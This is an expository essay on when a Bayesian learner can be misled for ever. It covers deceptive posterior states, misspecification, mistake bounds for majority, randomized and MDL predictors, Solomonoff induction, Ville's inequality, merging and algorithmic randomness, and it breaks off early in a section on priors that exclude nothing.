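# When can an environment mislead a Bayesian learner for ever?

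## What does it mean for a Bayesian learner to be misled for ever?

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. Statisticians use this method to estimate unknown quantities, and many philosophers treat it as a model of how a rational person changes their mind. Part of its appeal comes from theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a learner with enough evidence ends up right or very nearly right. When those conditions fail, the learner can go wrong in several quite different ways and stay wrong however much it observes.

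### Weighing two coins

Suppose someone keeps flipping a coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 75% of the time. These two possibilities make up the learner's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some prior weight. An environment is whatever produces the observations. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" all mean the same thing in this setting, a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation given the earlier ones. A hypothesis's prior weight, w, is its probability before any evidence. Let w be one half for each coin, so that the odds, the ratio of the two probabilities, start at 1 to 1.

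Each flip then has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable one hypothesis makes the evidence than the other does. For the weighted coin against the fair one, a head has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and a tail a ratio of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Bayes' rule, in its handiest form, is a multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence so far. If the first four flips are heads, heads, tails, heads, the learner's posteriors are as follows.

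| Flip | Likelihood ratio | Odds on the weighted coin | Posterior of the weighted coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| heads | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.692 | 0.673 |
| tails | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.529 | 0.632 |
| heads | 1.5 | 1.6875 | 0.628 | 0.657 |

A tail lowers the odds in favour of the weighted coin by a larger factor than a head raises them, so over a long run those odds rise only if more than about 63% of the flips are heads.

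The last column comes from the Bayes mixture, the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their current probabilities. Over a whole string of observations x, the mixture ξ gives the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

where ν₁(x) is the probability of x under the first hypothesis, and so on. For the four flips this comes to about 0.084. Since every term in the sum is zero or more, ξ(x) can never fall below any single term: ξ(x) ≥ wν(x) for every hypothesis ν in the class. This small inequality, which goes by the name of dominance, carries most of the guarantees that Bayesian learners enjoy. It also shows what they cost. A hypothesis with a prior weight of zero contributes nothing to the sum, and as Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses, no evidence whatever can then raise it above zero.

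### Kinds of environment

In a deterministic environment, the past, including the learner's actions, determines the next observation. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a deck of cards in a set order. In a stochastic environment, the past determines only the probabilities of the next observation, as with flips of a fair coin. They add that a real coin is close to deterministic once it leaves the thumb, and that "chance" is often a name for what we have not measured. In an adversarial environment, someone or something chooses the observations to make the learner do badly, possibly in reaction to what the learner does.

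The two-coin learner is easy to mislead. One of its hypotheses puts the probability of heads at exactly one half and the other puts it higher, so the learner's own probability of heads is always above one half. If it has to name the likelier side before each flip, it will name heads every time. An adversary who understands this can make every guess wrong by showing tails for ever. The resulting sequence is deterministic and easy to predict. "Adversarial" describes how the observations are produced, so an adversarial environment may also be deterministic or stochastic.

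The learner has trouble with the endless tails because neither of its coins behaves that way. A problem is realizable if the learner's hypothesis class contains the true environment; otherwise the learner is misspecified. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) restates the standard result in a simple market model with a finite list of hypotheses. A Bayesian learns the truth if it is on the list, and otherwise settles on the listed hypothesis closest to it. That hypothesis may still be far from the truth.

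### A hypothesis class with nearly everything in it

A learner can reduce the risk of excluding the true environment by considering as many hypotheses as possible. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayes mixture over, roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate. In its modern form, this universal mixture, M, includes all hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is also the probability that a general-purpose computer will print something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program.

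M is a theoretical tool, because no program can compute it exactly. A program can only approach its values, without showing how large the remaining error is. M also does not eliminate the problem of misspecification. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that the restriction to computable environments is itself an assumption about the world, though a very generous one, and that it is hard to say what would justify it. There are still practical methods related to M. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a neural network that learns to predict sequences from many different environments approximates a Bayes mixture over those environments, to the extent that its training succeeds.

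### Predicting, identifying and acting

A learner might aim to predict the next observation, to identify the true environment, or to act well. Writers on the subject do not all focus on the same goal. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, says that he is mostly concerned with prediction, and that a learner can predict well without ever identifying the true environment.

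Leike gives an example in which a learner predicts as well as someone who knows the truth, despite having a false belief. Suppose that a coin lands heads one time in three, but the learner is convinced that it lands heads one time in four. The learner predicts tails every time, as would someone who knew the true odds, so it never makes more mistakes than that person. Its false belief can still cost it money. Suppose that before each flip it is offered a ticket that costs 30 cents and pays a dollar on heads. The ticket is worth about 33 cents, but the learner values it at 25 cents and turns it down every time.

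Identifying the environment does not guarantee correct predictions either. Someone who knows for certain that a coin is fair will still miscall about half the flips. It is also often wrong to act on the most likely outcome. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10%, with a loss of 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. "No cancer" is much more likely, but acting on it has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 0.009 for treatment.

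A learner needs the right probabilities for decisions like these, not just the right best guess. Even the right probabilities for everything it will actually observe may not be enough if its choices determine what it observes.

### Certain of a falsehood

The worst outcome for a learner's beliefs is to converge, with growing confidence, on something false. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) precisely defines this failure and milder ones. The definitions concern a hypothesis H about an infinite sequence of observations, called a state, and the posterior of H as the learner sees more of that sequence. A state is veridical for H if the posterior tends to 1 when H is true and to 0 when H is false. It is deceptive if the posterior tends to the opposite value.

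The endless tails are a deceptive state for the two-coin learner. Let H be the claim that half the flips land heads in the long run, which for this learner is equivalent to the coin being fair. Every tail doubles the odds on the fair coin. After ten tails the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the posterior of H keeps rising towards 1. But H is false, because the long-run share of heads is zero.

The learner cannot tell from its own state of mind that it is wrong. Gong and colleagues call the certainty that a deceptive state produces "introspectively indistinguishable" from the certainty that a veridical one produces. Their 2020 preprint of *Deceptive Credences* says, "Certainty is certainty, full stop." William James had observed that no bell tolls to let us know when we have grasped a truth. Gong and colleagues argue that the learner's position is worse, because it does have a sense of having arrived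 at the truth, and has the same sense when it is deceived. The posterior already takes all the evidence into account, so the learner has no further evidence with which to doubt it.

A person who saw a hundred tails in a row would suspect the coin, but only because people can consider other hypotheses. A fair coin gives that run a probability of 2^(−100), the same as every other sequence of a hundred flips, so the run's improbability alone is not evidence against the fair coin. It becomes evidence only once the learner has a rival hypothesis, such as a coin with two tails, that makes the run more probable.

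The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, for any hypothesis that the full sequence of observations would settle, the learner's prior gives probability zero to the set of all non-veridical states. People disagree about how reassuring this is, because the probability comes from the learner itself.

### Near-certainty that comes and goes

A posterior can also keep approaching certainty in a falsehood and retreating from it for ever. Gong and colleagues call a state intermittently deceptive for H if it is not deceptive but the posterior comes arbitrarily close to the wrong value infinitely often. A state is intermittently veridical if the posterior comes arbitrarily close to the right value infinitely often without converging to it, and the same state can be both intermittently deceptive and intermittently veridical.

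A simple sequence does this to the two-coin learner: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The overall share of heads swings between about one third and about two thirds for ever, crossing the learner's break-even point of 63% each time. After 127 flips the odds are about 211 to 1 in favour of the weighted coin. After 255 flips they favour the fair coin by a factor of roughly 10^36, and after 511 they favour the weighted coin again, by about 745 million to 1. These swings in the odds grow as evidence accumulates. Both hypotheses are false, since the share of heads never settles, but the learner becomes almost certain of each in turn.

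### Permanent indecision

A posterior may instead never come near either 0 or 1. Gong and colleagues mention an example in which it stays at exactly one half after every observation. The same thing happens if we replace the weighted coin with a second fair coin made of a different metal. Both hypotheses then give the same probabilities to everything the learner will observe, which makes them unidentifiable, and the odds remain at 1 to 1 for ever. *Bayesian Learning without Recall* (2016) states that, when a learner receives repeated signals and there are finitely many possible truths, its posterior for the actual truth tends to 1 only if every rival gives those signals different probabilities than the truth does.

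Gong and colleagues rank the failures and treat permanent indecision as one of the milder ones, less serious than any in which the learner is repeatedly almost sure of a falsehood. They acknowledge that this order reflects a preference for avoiding deception over reaching the truth. The order seems right for a learner that only has to hold opinions, but if the learner has to act on them, it might be reasonable to ask how much harm each kind of mistake does before accepting it.

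### Endless errors and endless poor choices

The remaining failures concern what the learner does with its beliefs. It may keep making prediction errors for ever. The sensible measure of this failure is how many more errors the learner makes than a predictor that knows the true environment, because even a predictor that knows a coin is fair will keep making errors without having been misled. For the two-coin learner faced with endless tails, this excess grows by one with every flip. If its hypotheses had included endless tails, with any prior weight above zero, it would have made only finitely many errors.

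Last, a learner can predict everything it sees correctly and still act badly for ever. Suppose it has two slot machines and knows that the left one pays a dollar on every pull. It believes that the right one pays two dollars on every pull with probability 0.4, and that with probability 0.6 it pays nothing and permanently breaks both machines. Trying the right machine once would reveal which hypothesis is true, but the expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 dollars a round from then on, compared with a certain dollar from the left. So the learner plays the left machine for ever. If the right machine actually pays two dollars, the learner earns half of what it could have earned, even though all its predictions about the left machine come true. Its odds on the two hypotheses never change, because the hypotheses disagree only about a machine it never tries. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary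 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) identifies this as the main obstacle to proving that Bayesian players converge in games and other unknown environments, since they may believe that exploring is too dangerous.

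## Why does a deterministic environment allow only a limited number of errors?

The two-coin learner can see a thousand tails in a row and still not rule out either coin, because each coin sometimes lands tails. A deterministic hypothesis is easier to refute because it allows only one next observation. The first observation that contradicts it permanently reduces its weight to zero. A learner whose hypotheses are all deterministic therefore learns by discarding those that the data contradict and predicting with the rest. The data never contradict the true hypothesis, so if it is in the class, every error removes some of its rivals' weight, and their total weight is finite.

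### The majority bound

Suppose the class is countable, meaning that its hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let W be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that still fit the data, which starts at 1. The learner always predicts the observation whose supporting hypotheses hold the largest share of W.

Suppose that a prediction turns out wrong. The hypotheses that favoured the true observation had at most half of W, or the learner would have predicted it. All the others now drop out, so W falls to half its former size or less. After E errors, W is at most 2^(−E). But the true hypothesis is still there with its prior weight w, so W can never fall below w. Putting the two together:

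w ≤ W ≤ 2^(−E), and therefore E ≤ log₂(1/w)

Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks give essentially this proof in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* and trace it to work that two of them published in the early 1970s. The proof doesn't involve chance, so even an adversary who chooses each observation after hearing the prediction cannot force more errors, as long as the observations keep fitting some hypothesis of weight w.

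With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the true one has a prior weight w of 1/1,024, and the learner makes at most 10 errors, however long it predicts. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner makes at most 19 errors.

The limit of 10 errors can be reached. Suppose the 1,024 hypotheses are all the strings of ten binary digits, each followed by zeros for ever. At each of the first ten digits, half of the surviving hypotheses predict 0 and half predict 1. Whatever rule the learner uses to break these ties, its first ten predictions are all wrong for one of the 1,024 sequences.

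The hypotheses on an infinite list cannot all have equal weights, because the weights would not add up to 1. If the mth hypothesis has a weight proportional to 1/m², the learner makes at most about 2 log₂ m errors when that hypothesis is true, or about 20 for the 1,024th. Freivalds and colleagues reduce the main term of this bound to log₂ m by using weights that fall off more slowly. They also construct a list on which no computable method does much better.

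The error bound grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, so a learner can use an enormous class and still make relatively few errors. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Online Learning*, points out that a majority vote over all Python programs shorter than b bits makes at most b mistakes if one of the programs is right. But the running time grows with the number of programs, which could be about 10^30 for b = 100.

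### Predicting at random

A learner can also choose its prediction at random, using its mixture's probabilities. If the mixture gives a 70% probability that the next digit is 1, the learner predicts 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%.

Let p be the mixture's probability for the observation that actually comes next. The learner makes an error with probability 1 − p. At the same time the surviving weight shrinks to p times its former size, because every hypothesis that expected something else drops out. Since W never falls below w, all the p's multiplied together come to at least w. And 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm, so adding up the error probabilities gives

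expected errors ≤ ln(1/w)

Hutter proves the bound this way. For the 1,024 hypotheses it comes to about 6.9.

The difference between 10 and 6.9 comes from how each learner's errors depend on the weight lost. The majority learner makes an error only when at least half the surviving weight is wrong. The random learner's chance of error at each step equals the fraction of surviving weight that is wrong. If half the weight disappears in one step, the random learner makes half an error on average. If 1% of the remaining weight disappears at a time, halving it takes 69 steps, which add up to about 0.69 expected errors. As the steps get smaller, this total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At that limit, ten halvings produce 6.93 expected errors.

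The random learner has the smaller bound, but the majority learner does better on some problems. On the ten-digit strings, the random learner makes 5 errors on average, against a worst case of 10 for the majority learner. The order is reversed for another class of 1,024 sequences, in which one sequence is ones for ever and the others begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,022 ones before switching to zeros for ever. If the true sequence is ones for ever, just one of the remaining sequences predicts a zero at each step. The majority learner therefore makes at most one error, which can happen only when two sequences remain and it has to break a tie. The random learner errs with probability 1/1,024 at the first step, 1/1,023 at the second, and so on up to 1/2, which adds up to about 6.5 expected errors.

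### Trusting one hypothesis at a time

Many practical learners commit to a single hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the hypothesis and the data together. A deterministic hypothesis either reproduces the data exactly or fails, so the learner predicts with the simplest hypothesis that has not yet failed. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains that this learner makes at most m − 1 errors if the true hypothesis is the m-th simplest, because each error rules out at least one of the hypotheses ahead of it.

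The learner can make that many errors. Suppose it goes through the switching sequences in order, from the earliest switch to the latest, with "ones for ever" last. At every step it predicts using the hypothesis that the switch happens at that step, and it is wrong 1,023 times in a row.

| Learner | Ten digits, then zeros (worst case) | Possible switch to zeros (truth: ones for ever) | Bound for any 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses |
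|---|---|---|---|
| First survivor | 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Majority | 10 | at most 1 | 10 |
| Random | 5 expected | about 6.5 expected | about 6.9 expected |

Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* uses almost the same sequences to show that MDL's guarantee is exponentially weaker than the Bayes mixture's. MDL's total error can grow in proportion to 1/w, while the mixture's stays below ln(1/w). Poland and Hutter also note that learners like MDL are common. For example, someone who trains a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicts with that one network is roughly following MDL.

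The example looks worse than it should because of the order of the list. A learner that sorted its hypotheses by simplicity would try "ones for ever" almost at once, but a more complex truth could still come late in the list. If the true program is k bits long, up to 2^k − 1 shorter programs may come before it. A majority learner that gives the true program a weight of 2^(−k) makes at most k errors.

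Trusting a single surviving hypothesis appeals to anyone who wants an explanation as well as predictions. After its last error, the learner keeps a correct hypothesis forever, though it has no way to know that it has made its last error. Freivalds and colleagues credit this result to E. M. Gold, who called it identification in the limit.

Identifying the true hypothesis by its place on the list can be much harder than predicting. Freivalds and colleagues construct lists on which any computable, non-random learner must, in the worst case, change its answer a number of times proportional to the length of the list so far. This happens because the learner can't always determine whether two entries are duplicates. If a program can determine this for any two entries, the number of changes can grow arbitrarily slowly.

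Randomness helps here too. In *Inductive Inference of Functions by Probabilistic Strategies*, Podnieks considers a learner that picks at random, in proportion to weight, a hypothesis that fits the data so far, and keeps it until the data contradict it. The learner changes its hypothesis at most ln(1/w) times in expectation, even when it has to give the hypothesis's position on the list.

### The bound for the universal mixture

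Solomonoff's universal mixture M extends the guarantee to every sequence that a computer can generate. Suppose that a program of k bits prints the sequence. That program alone contributes 2^(−k) to the probability that M gives to any beginning of the sequence, however long. The calculation for the random learner then works with 2^(−k) in place of w:

total error of M ≤ ln(2^k) = k ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

Total error is the sum, over all steps, of one minus the probability M assigns to the true next symbol. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, M's total error over the infinitely many digits is at most 693. By the halving argument, a learner that always predicts the more likely digit under M makes at most 1,000 errors. The program length k depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most a constant.

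Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem limits the sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones. This alone does not limit the number of errors, because the differences can add up to infinity even when their squares do not. For example, the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 1.64, but the numbers themselves add up to infinity. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) proves that M makes finitely many errors in expectation whenever a predictor that knows the true probabilities does. In a deterministic environment, that predictor makes no errors, so M makes only finitely many.

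No other method could do much better on all sequences. There are 2^k possible strings of k bits, and any fixed rule for predicting them gets every bit of some string wrong. For a particular sequence, though, the bound can be far too high. Hutter imagines a learner that repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows a total error of about 693,000, but nearly all of that is for the first picture. A separate bound on future error depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the environment given what the learner has already seen, plus a small term for the number of observations. This bound is much lower after one picture because very little remains to describe.

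### Classes too large to list

The majority bound applies only if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses. At most ten hypotheses can have a weight of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a weight of a hundredth or more, and so on, so all the hypotheses with positive weight can be put in a list.

Whether the possible rules are countable can matter even in a very simple problem. Suppose the learner sees numbers between 0 and 1 and has to say whether each one is above a hidden threshold. If the threshold must be a fraction, the possible thresholds are countable and the learner can make only finitely many errors. If it may be any real number, someone who knows the learner's method can keep choosing a number inside the interval where the threshold might still lie, and give the answer the learner did not predict.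 The interval narrows around a real threshold that fits every answer. The learner is therefore wrong every time, even though the answers follow a fixed rule of the permitted kind.

A learner can also limit its errors on some uncountable classes. If exactly one real number gets the answer "yes", the learner can say "no" until it sees a "yes", and it makes at most one error. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, showed that a learner can guarantee finitely many errors, with a limit that may depend on which hypothesis is true, if and only if the class is a countable union of smaller classes, each with a single limit that holds for all its members. A countable class always qualifies, because each hypothesis can be a class of its own.

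### Late errors, costly errors and missing truths

The bound limits how many errors the learner makes but not when it makes them, so a long run of correct predictions does not show that it will make no more errors. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses, ones for ever and a million ones followed by zeros, and gives the first more weight. It can make only one error, but if the second hypothesis is true, that error comes after a million correct predictions. Until then both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the learner's posterior does not change. Hutter points out that the switch from ones to zeros can come as late as one likes.

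The bound on errors is also higher when the learner has to predict further ahead. If it has to predict ten steps ahead, it may repeat a mistake ten times before discovering the first one, so the bound grows tenfold, from 10 errors to 100 in the case of the 1,024 hypotheses. If it has to predict the entire future at once, it is still right eventually, but the number of errors can no longer be bounded in terms of w.

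The bound limits the number of errors but not the cost of each one. If no single error can cost more than $1,000, ten errors cost at most $10,000. But if the stakes can rise without limit, a single late error may cost more than all the earlier successes earned. The bound also covers only predictions of what the learner actually observes. The learner at the two slot machines already predicted its observations correctly, so the bound does not help it.

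Finally, the class must contain a true hypothesis that matches every digit of the observed data. If someone miscopies a single digit, the learner permanently rules out the true hypothesis, and the guarantee no longer holds. In a finite class, the learner may eventually rule out every hypothesis, and applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing by zero. It could guard against this with hypotheses that allow for occasional mistakes in the data. But such hypotheses give every digit some probability, so no single observation can eliminate them, and the halving argument no longer applies.

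## How far can chance mislead a learner whose hypotheses include the truth?

In a random environment, the data may never contradict a false hypothesis. Suppose the two-coin learner's coin is fair. Flips can make the rival coin, which lands heads 75% of the time, less and less likely, but they can never rule it out, and an unlucky run can make it look more likely for a while. Starting from even odds, eight heads in a row raise the odds on the wrong coin to 1.5^8 to 1, or about 25.6 to 1. A fair coin lands heads eight times in a row with probability 1/256. The majority bound held for every possible sequence, but here we can only bound how likely chance is to mislead the learner, and by how much.

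### A limit on misleading evidence

If the coin is fair, the weighted coin's likelihood ratios of 1.5 for a head and 0.5 for a tail average exactly 1, so the expected ratio after the next flip equals the ratio now. Something similar holds for any truth μ and any falsehood ν. After observations x the ratio is ν(x)/μ(x), and the truth produces x with probability μ(x). Summing over all the strings of a given length that the truth can produce,

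mean ratio = Σ μ(x) × ν(x)/μ(x) = Σ ν(x) ≤ 1

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same cancellation to show that the posterior odds on a false hypothesis do not rise on average.

Now imagine freezing the ratio at the moment it first reaches some number k. The mean is still at most 1, because the ratio was not going to rise on average anyway. Let p be the probability that the ratio ever reaches k. The cases in which it does contribute at least k × p to the mean, and the other cases contribute zero or more. So k × p is at most 1, and

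probability that the ratio ever reaches k ≤ 1/k

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this inequality in his 1939 thesis. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains it through gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar, bets at odds set by the true probabilities, and never risks more than he has. His fortune behaves like the likelihood ratio. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it, the odds of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets are no better than 50/50.

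This result covers the whole infinite run, so it holds even if someone stops the experiment at the most misleading moment. For the two-coin learner, the odds on the wrong coin have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 to 1.

The real chance is somewhat lower, because the ratio usually jumps past the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) turns the inequality into an equation by accounting for this overshoot and for whatever remains of the ratio on runs that never reach the threshold. With the two coins, the ratio tends to zero on those runs, so the chance of reaching 20, multiplied by the average ratio at the moment of reaching it, is exactly 1. The ratio is below 20 before the head that takes it to the threshold and below 30 afterwards, so the chance must lie between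 1 in 30 and 1 in 20. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives cases in which Ville's bound is exact, where the ratio moves continuously and cannot overshoot.

In a typical run, the ratio is far below its mean of 1. After 50 heads and 50 tails, for example, it is 0.75^50, which favours the fair coin by about 1.8 million to 1. The mean stays at 1 only because a few extremely rare runs have enormous ratios. The KL divergence is a better guide to what usually happens. It is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the truth over a hypothesis, when the data come from the truth. For the weighted coin it is about 0.144 per flip, using natural logarithms.

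### Many rivals at once

A learner with many false hypotheses has more ways to go wrong. Suppose it gives half its prior weight to a fair coin and divides the other half equally among 1,024 rivals. Each rival specifies a different string for the first ten flips and agrees with the fair coin after that. Whatever the first ten flips are, one rival matches them exactly, and its likelihood ratio against the fair coin is 1,024. Someone who looks for the best-fitting hypothesis is therefore certain to find strong evidence for a false one.

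The successful rival had only 1/1,024 of the rivals' weight, which cancels its ratio of 1,024, so the Bayesian learner's posterior for the fair coin is still one half. Ville's inequality applies to the weighted average of the rivals' ratios, however many rivals there are. If the truth has a prior weight of one half, its posterior has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever falling to 1%. If the truth starts at one in a million, the inequality is much less reassuring, because the learner already thinks the truth is almost certainly false, and the inequality only limits the chance that the evidence will lower its posterior much further.

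### Solomonoff's bound on prediction error

Ville's inequality limits false belief at any moment. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error of the learner's predictions over an infinite run. For observations with two possible values, such as heads and tails, it is

expected total of (learner's probability − true probability)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the truth. The proof starts from dominance, which means that the log likelihood ratio of the truth against the mixture can never exceed ln(1/w). That log ratio is a sum with one term for each observation, and the expected value of each term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's at that step. A standard inequality makes each of these divergences at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Twice the expected total squared error is therefore at most ln(1/w).

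For two equally weighted coins the limit is about 0.35, so on average the learner's probability of heads can be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 34 flips. For the universal mixture and an environment that takes k bits to describe, the limit is about 0.35k, up to a constant.

*On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that the learner's total error is very unlikely to be far above the bound on its expected value. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. If w is the prior probability the learner gives to the truth, the expected total error is at most ln(1/w), and the chance that the total exceeds ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 10, that chance is less than 1%.

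Good probabilities also lead to good guesses. Suppose that a predictor who knows the true probabilities makes L errors on average. Hutter proves that a learner who always names the observation its mixture finds likeliest makes at most

(√L + √(2 ln(1/w)))²

errors on average. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and L = 10,000, this comes to about 10,760. The excess can keep growing as L grows, but it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total.

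Noise can even make some classes easier to handle. In the last section, an adversary could force endless errors on a learner trying to find a hidden threshold that might be any real number. A learner does better when predicting flips of a coin whose probability of heads might be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. No single value has positive prior weight, so Solomonoff's bound does not apply directly. But assuming a 50.01% chance of heads predicts a fair coin almost as well as assuming 50%, so the learner can rely on values close to the true one. Hutter's formula gives an upper bound on total squared error for a fair coin of about 3.3 after a million flips. The bound rises by only about 1.7 each time the number of flips grows a thousandfold.

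### Agreement about the whole future

Solomonoff's bound concerns the next observation. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about all later observations at once. Their theorem requires that every event to which the learner gives probability zero also has true probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity. A learner that gives the truth any positive weight w always meets this condition, because its probability for any event is at least w times the true one. With true probability one, the largest difference between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, over all events in the infinite future, then tends to zero as observations accumulate. Blackwell and Dubins called this merging. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

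The learner with an unknown coin does not meet this condition. Suppose the coin is fair. The true probability that exactly half of all flips land heads in the long run is then 1. But the learner spreads its belief over a continuous range of possible biases, so it always gives this event probability zero. The disagreement never shrinks, even though the learner's predictions of the next flip become as accurate as one likes. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called agreement about the next observation weak merging, and it is enough for most practical purposes.

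Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, recall a condition that separates these cases exactly. If the true measure and the learner's measure both give every finite string positive probability, absolute continuity holds exactly when the sum of the learner's squared Hellinger errors is finite with true probability one. The learner with the unknown coin fails this condition because its squared errors add up to infinity, even though they shrink to zero.

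Many philosophers value merging because it answers the common complaint that the choice of a Bayesian prior is arbitrary. Two learners who start with different priors will come to agree if neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. They could still agree on something false if neither considers the truth possible.

### What "with probability one" leaves out

These convergence results hold with true probability one, but not necessarily on every sequence. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) recounts that in 1916 the mathematician Hermann Weyl already wanted to know more about which cases such theorems cover. Every particular infinite sequence of fair flips has probability zero, including the one that actually occurs. A fair coin could land tails for ever, and the universal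 mixture would then become nearly certain of tails, though the true probability stayed at one half.

That failure is easy to excuse, because endless tails look nothing like the flips of a fair coin. This leaves open whether the universal mixture converges on every sequence that does look random. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a sequence as random if it passes every computable test of randomness, such as the test that half the digits are ones in the long run. Leonid Levin found an equivalent definition, in which a sequence is random if the likelihood ratio for the universal mixture against the truth never exceeds some finite limit. By Ville's inequality, the truth produces a random sequence with probability one.

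Hutter and Muchnik showed that the predictions of some universal mixtures fail to converge to the true probabilities on some random sequences. They build a sequence of zeros and ones from a universal mixture M, writing 0 at the nth place if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the string then never exceeds the fair coin's, so the sequence is random by Levin's definition. No program can print the sequence, but a program can produce better and better approximations to it. Hutter and Muchnik use these to build a hypothesis that gives 0 a probability of 1 wherever the sequence has a 0 followed by a 1. They then form a new universal mixture with eight ninths of its weight on this hypothesis and one ninth on M. At each of those zeros, which make up about a quarter of all digits, the new mixture gives 0 a probability of at least two thirds.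 The true probability is one half, so the difference never disappears.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence of this kind, so no choice of weights avoids the problem. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument from the fair coin to any computable environment in which the probability of each next digit stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

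The failure is real but mild. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, and constructing one requires solving the halting problem, which means determining which programs eventually stop. No computer can do this in general. Dominance also holds on every sequence. The mixture's probability for the digits so far never falls below a fixed fraction of the fair coin's, so its total log loss exceeds the fair coin's by at most a constant. At the zeros where the failure occurs, the mixture favours the digit that actually comes.

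A stricter definition of randomness also removes the problem. Lattimore and Hutter report a proof that every universal mixture converges on any sequence that passes all randomness tests, including tests that can use answers to the halting problem. Hutter and Muchnik built a predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it is not universal.

Huttegger and colleagues (2026) suggest that the trouble arises because M is not computable. They consider computable predictors that give every finite string positive probability and are close to the truth, meaning that the expected log likelihood ratio of the truth against the predictor stays bounded. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly if, for every such predictor, the KL divergences of its successive predictions along the sequence have a finite sum. Schnorr randomness, which is slightly weaker, corresponds in the same way to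 predictors for which the limiting expected log ratio is computable. A computable Bayes mixture that gives the truth positive weight is always close enough, so it converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. The exact set of sequences on which M converges remains unknown.

### Doob's theorem and the learner's own viewpoint

According to Doob's theorem, a Bayesian learner is certain in advance that its posterior will converge on the truth about any hypothesis H that the full sequence of observations would settle. This is because the learner never expects its posterior to rise or fall on average, and a quantity that stays between 0 and 1 with no expected drift converges with probability one. Since the full sequence settles H, the limit is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false.

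This argument uses only the learner's own probabilities. That makes no difference if the learner gives the truth positive weight, because any event the learner gives probability zero then also has a true probability of zero. Otherwise, we may learn little from the theorem about what will actually happen.

The learner with an unknown coin is certain from the start that the share of heads will settle on some value. If it sees the sequence of ever-doubling runs from the first section, the share never settles, but no finite number of flips contradicts its belief, so it remains certain of a falsehood. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner gives every finite string positive probability and is certain of a hypothesis that could be false, every sequence on which the hypothesis is false deceives it. Doob's theorem still holds, because the learner gives those sequences a total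 probability of zero.

### A prior that excludes nothing

In many simple problems, including that of the unknown coin, it is enough for the learner to approach the truth that the prior gives some probability to hypotheses as close to the truth as one likes. The statistician David Freedman showed in 1963 that this can fail when infinitely many different observations are possible.

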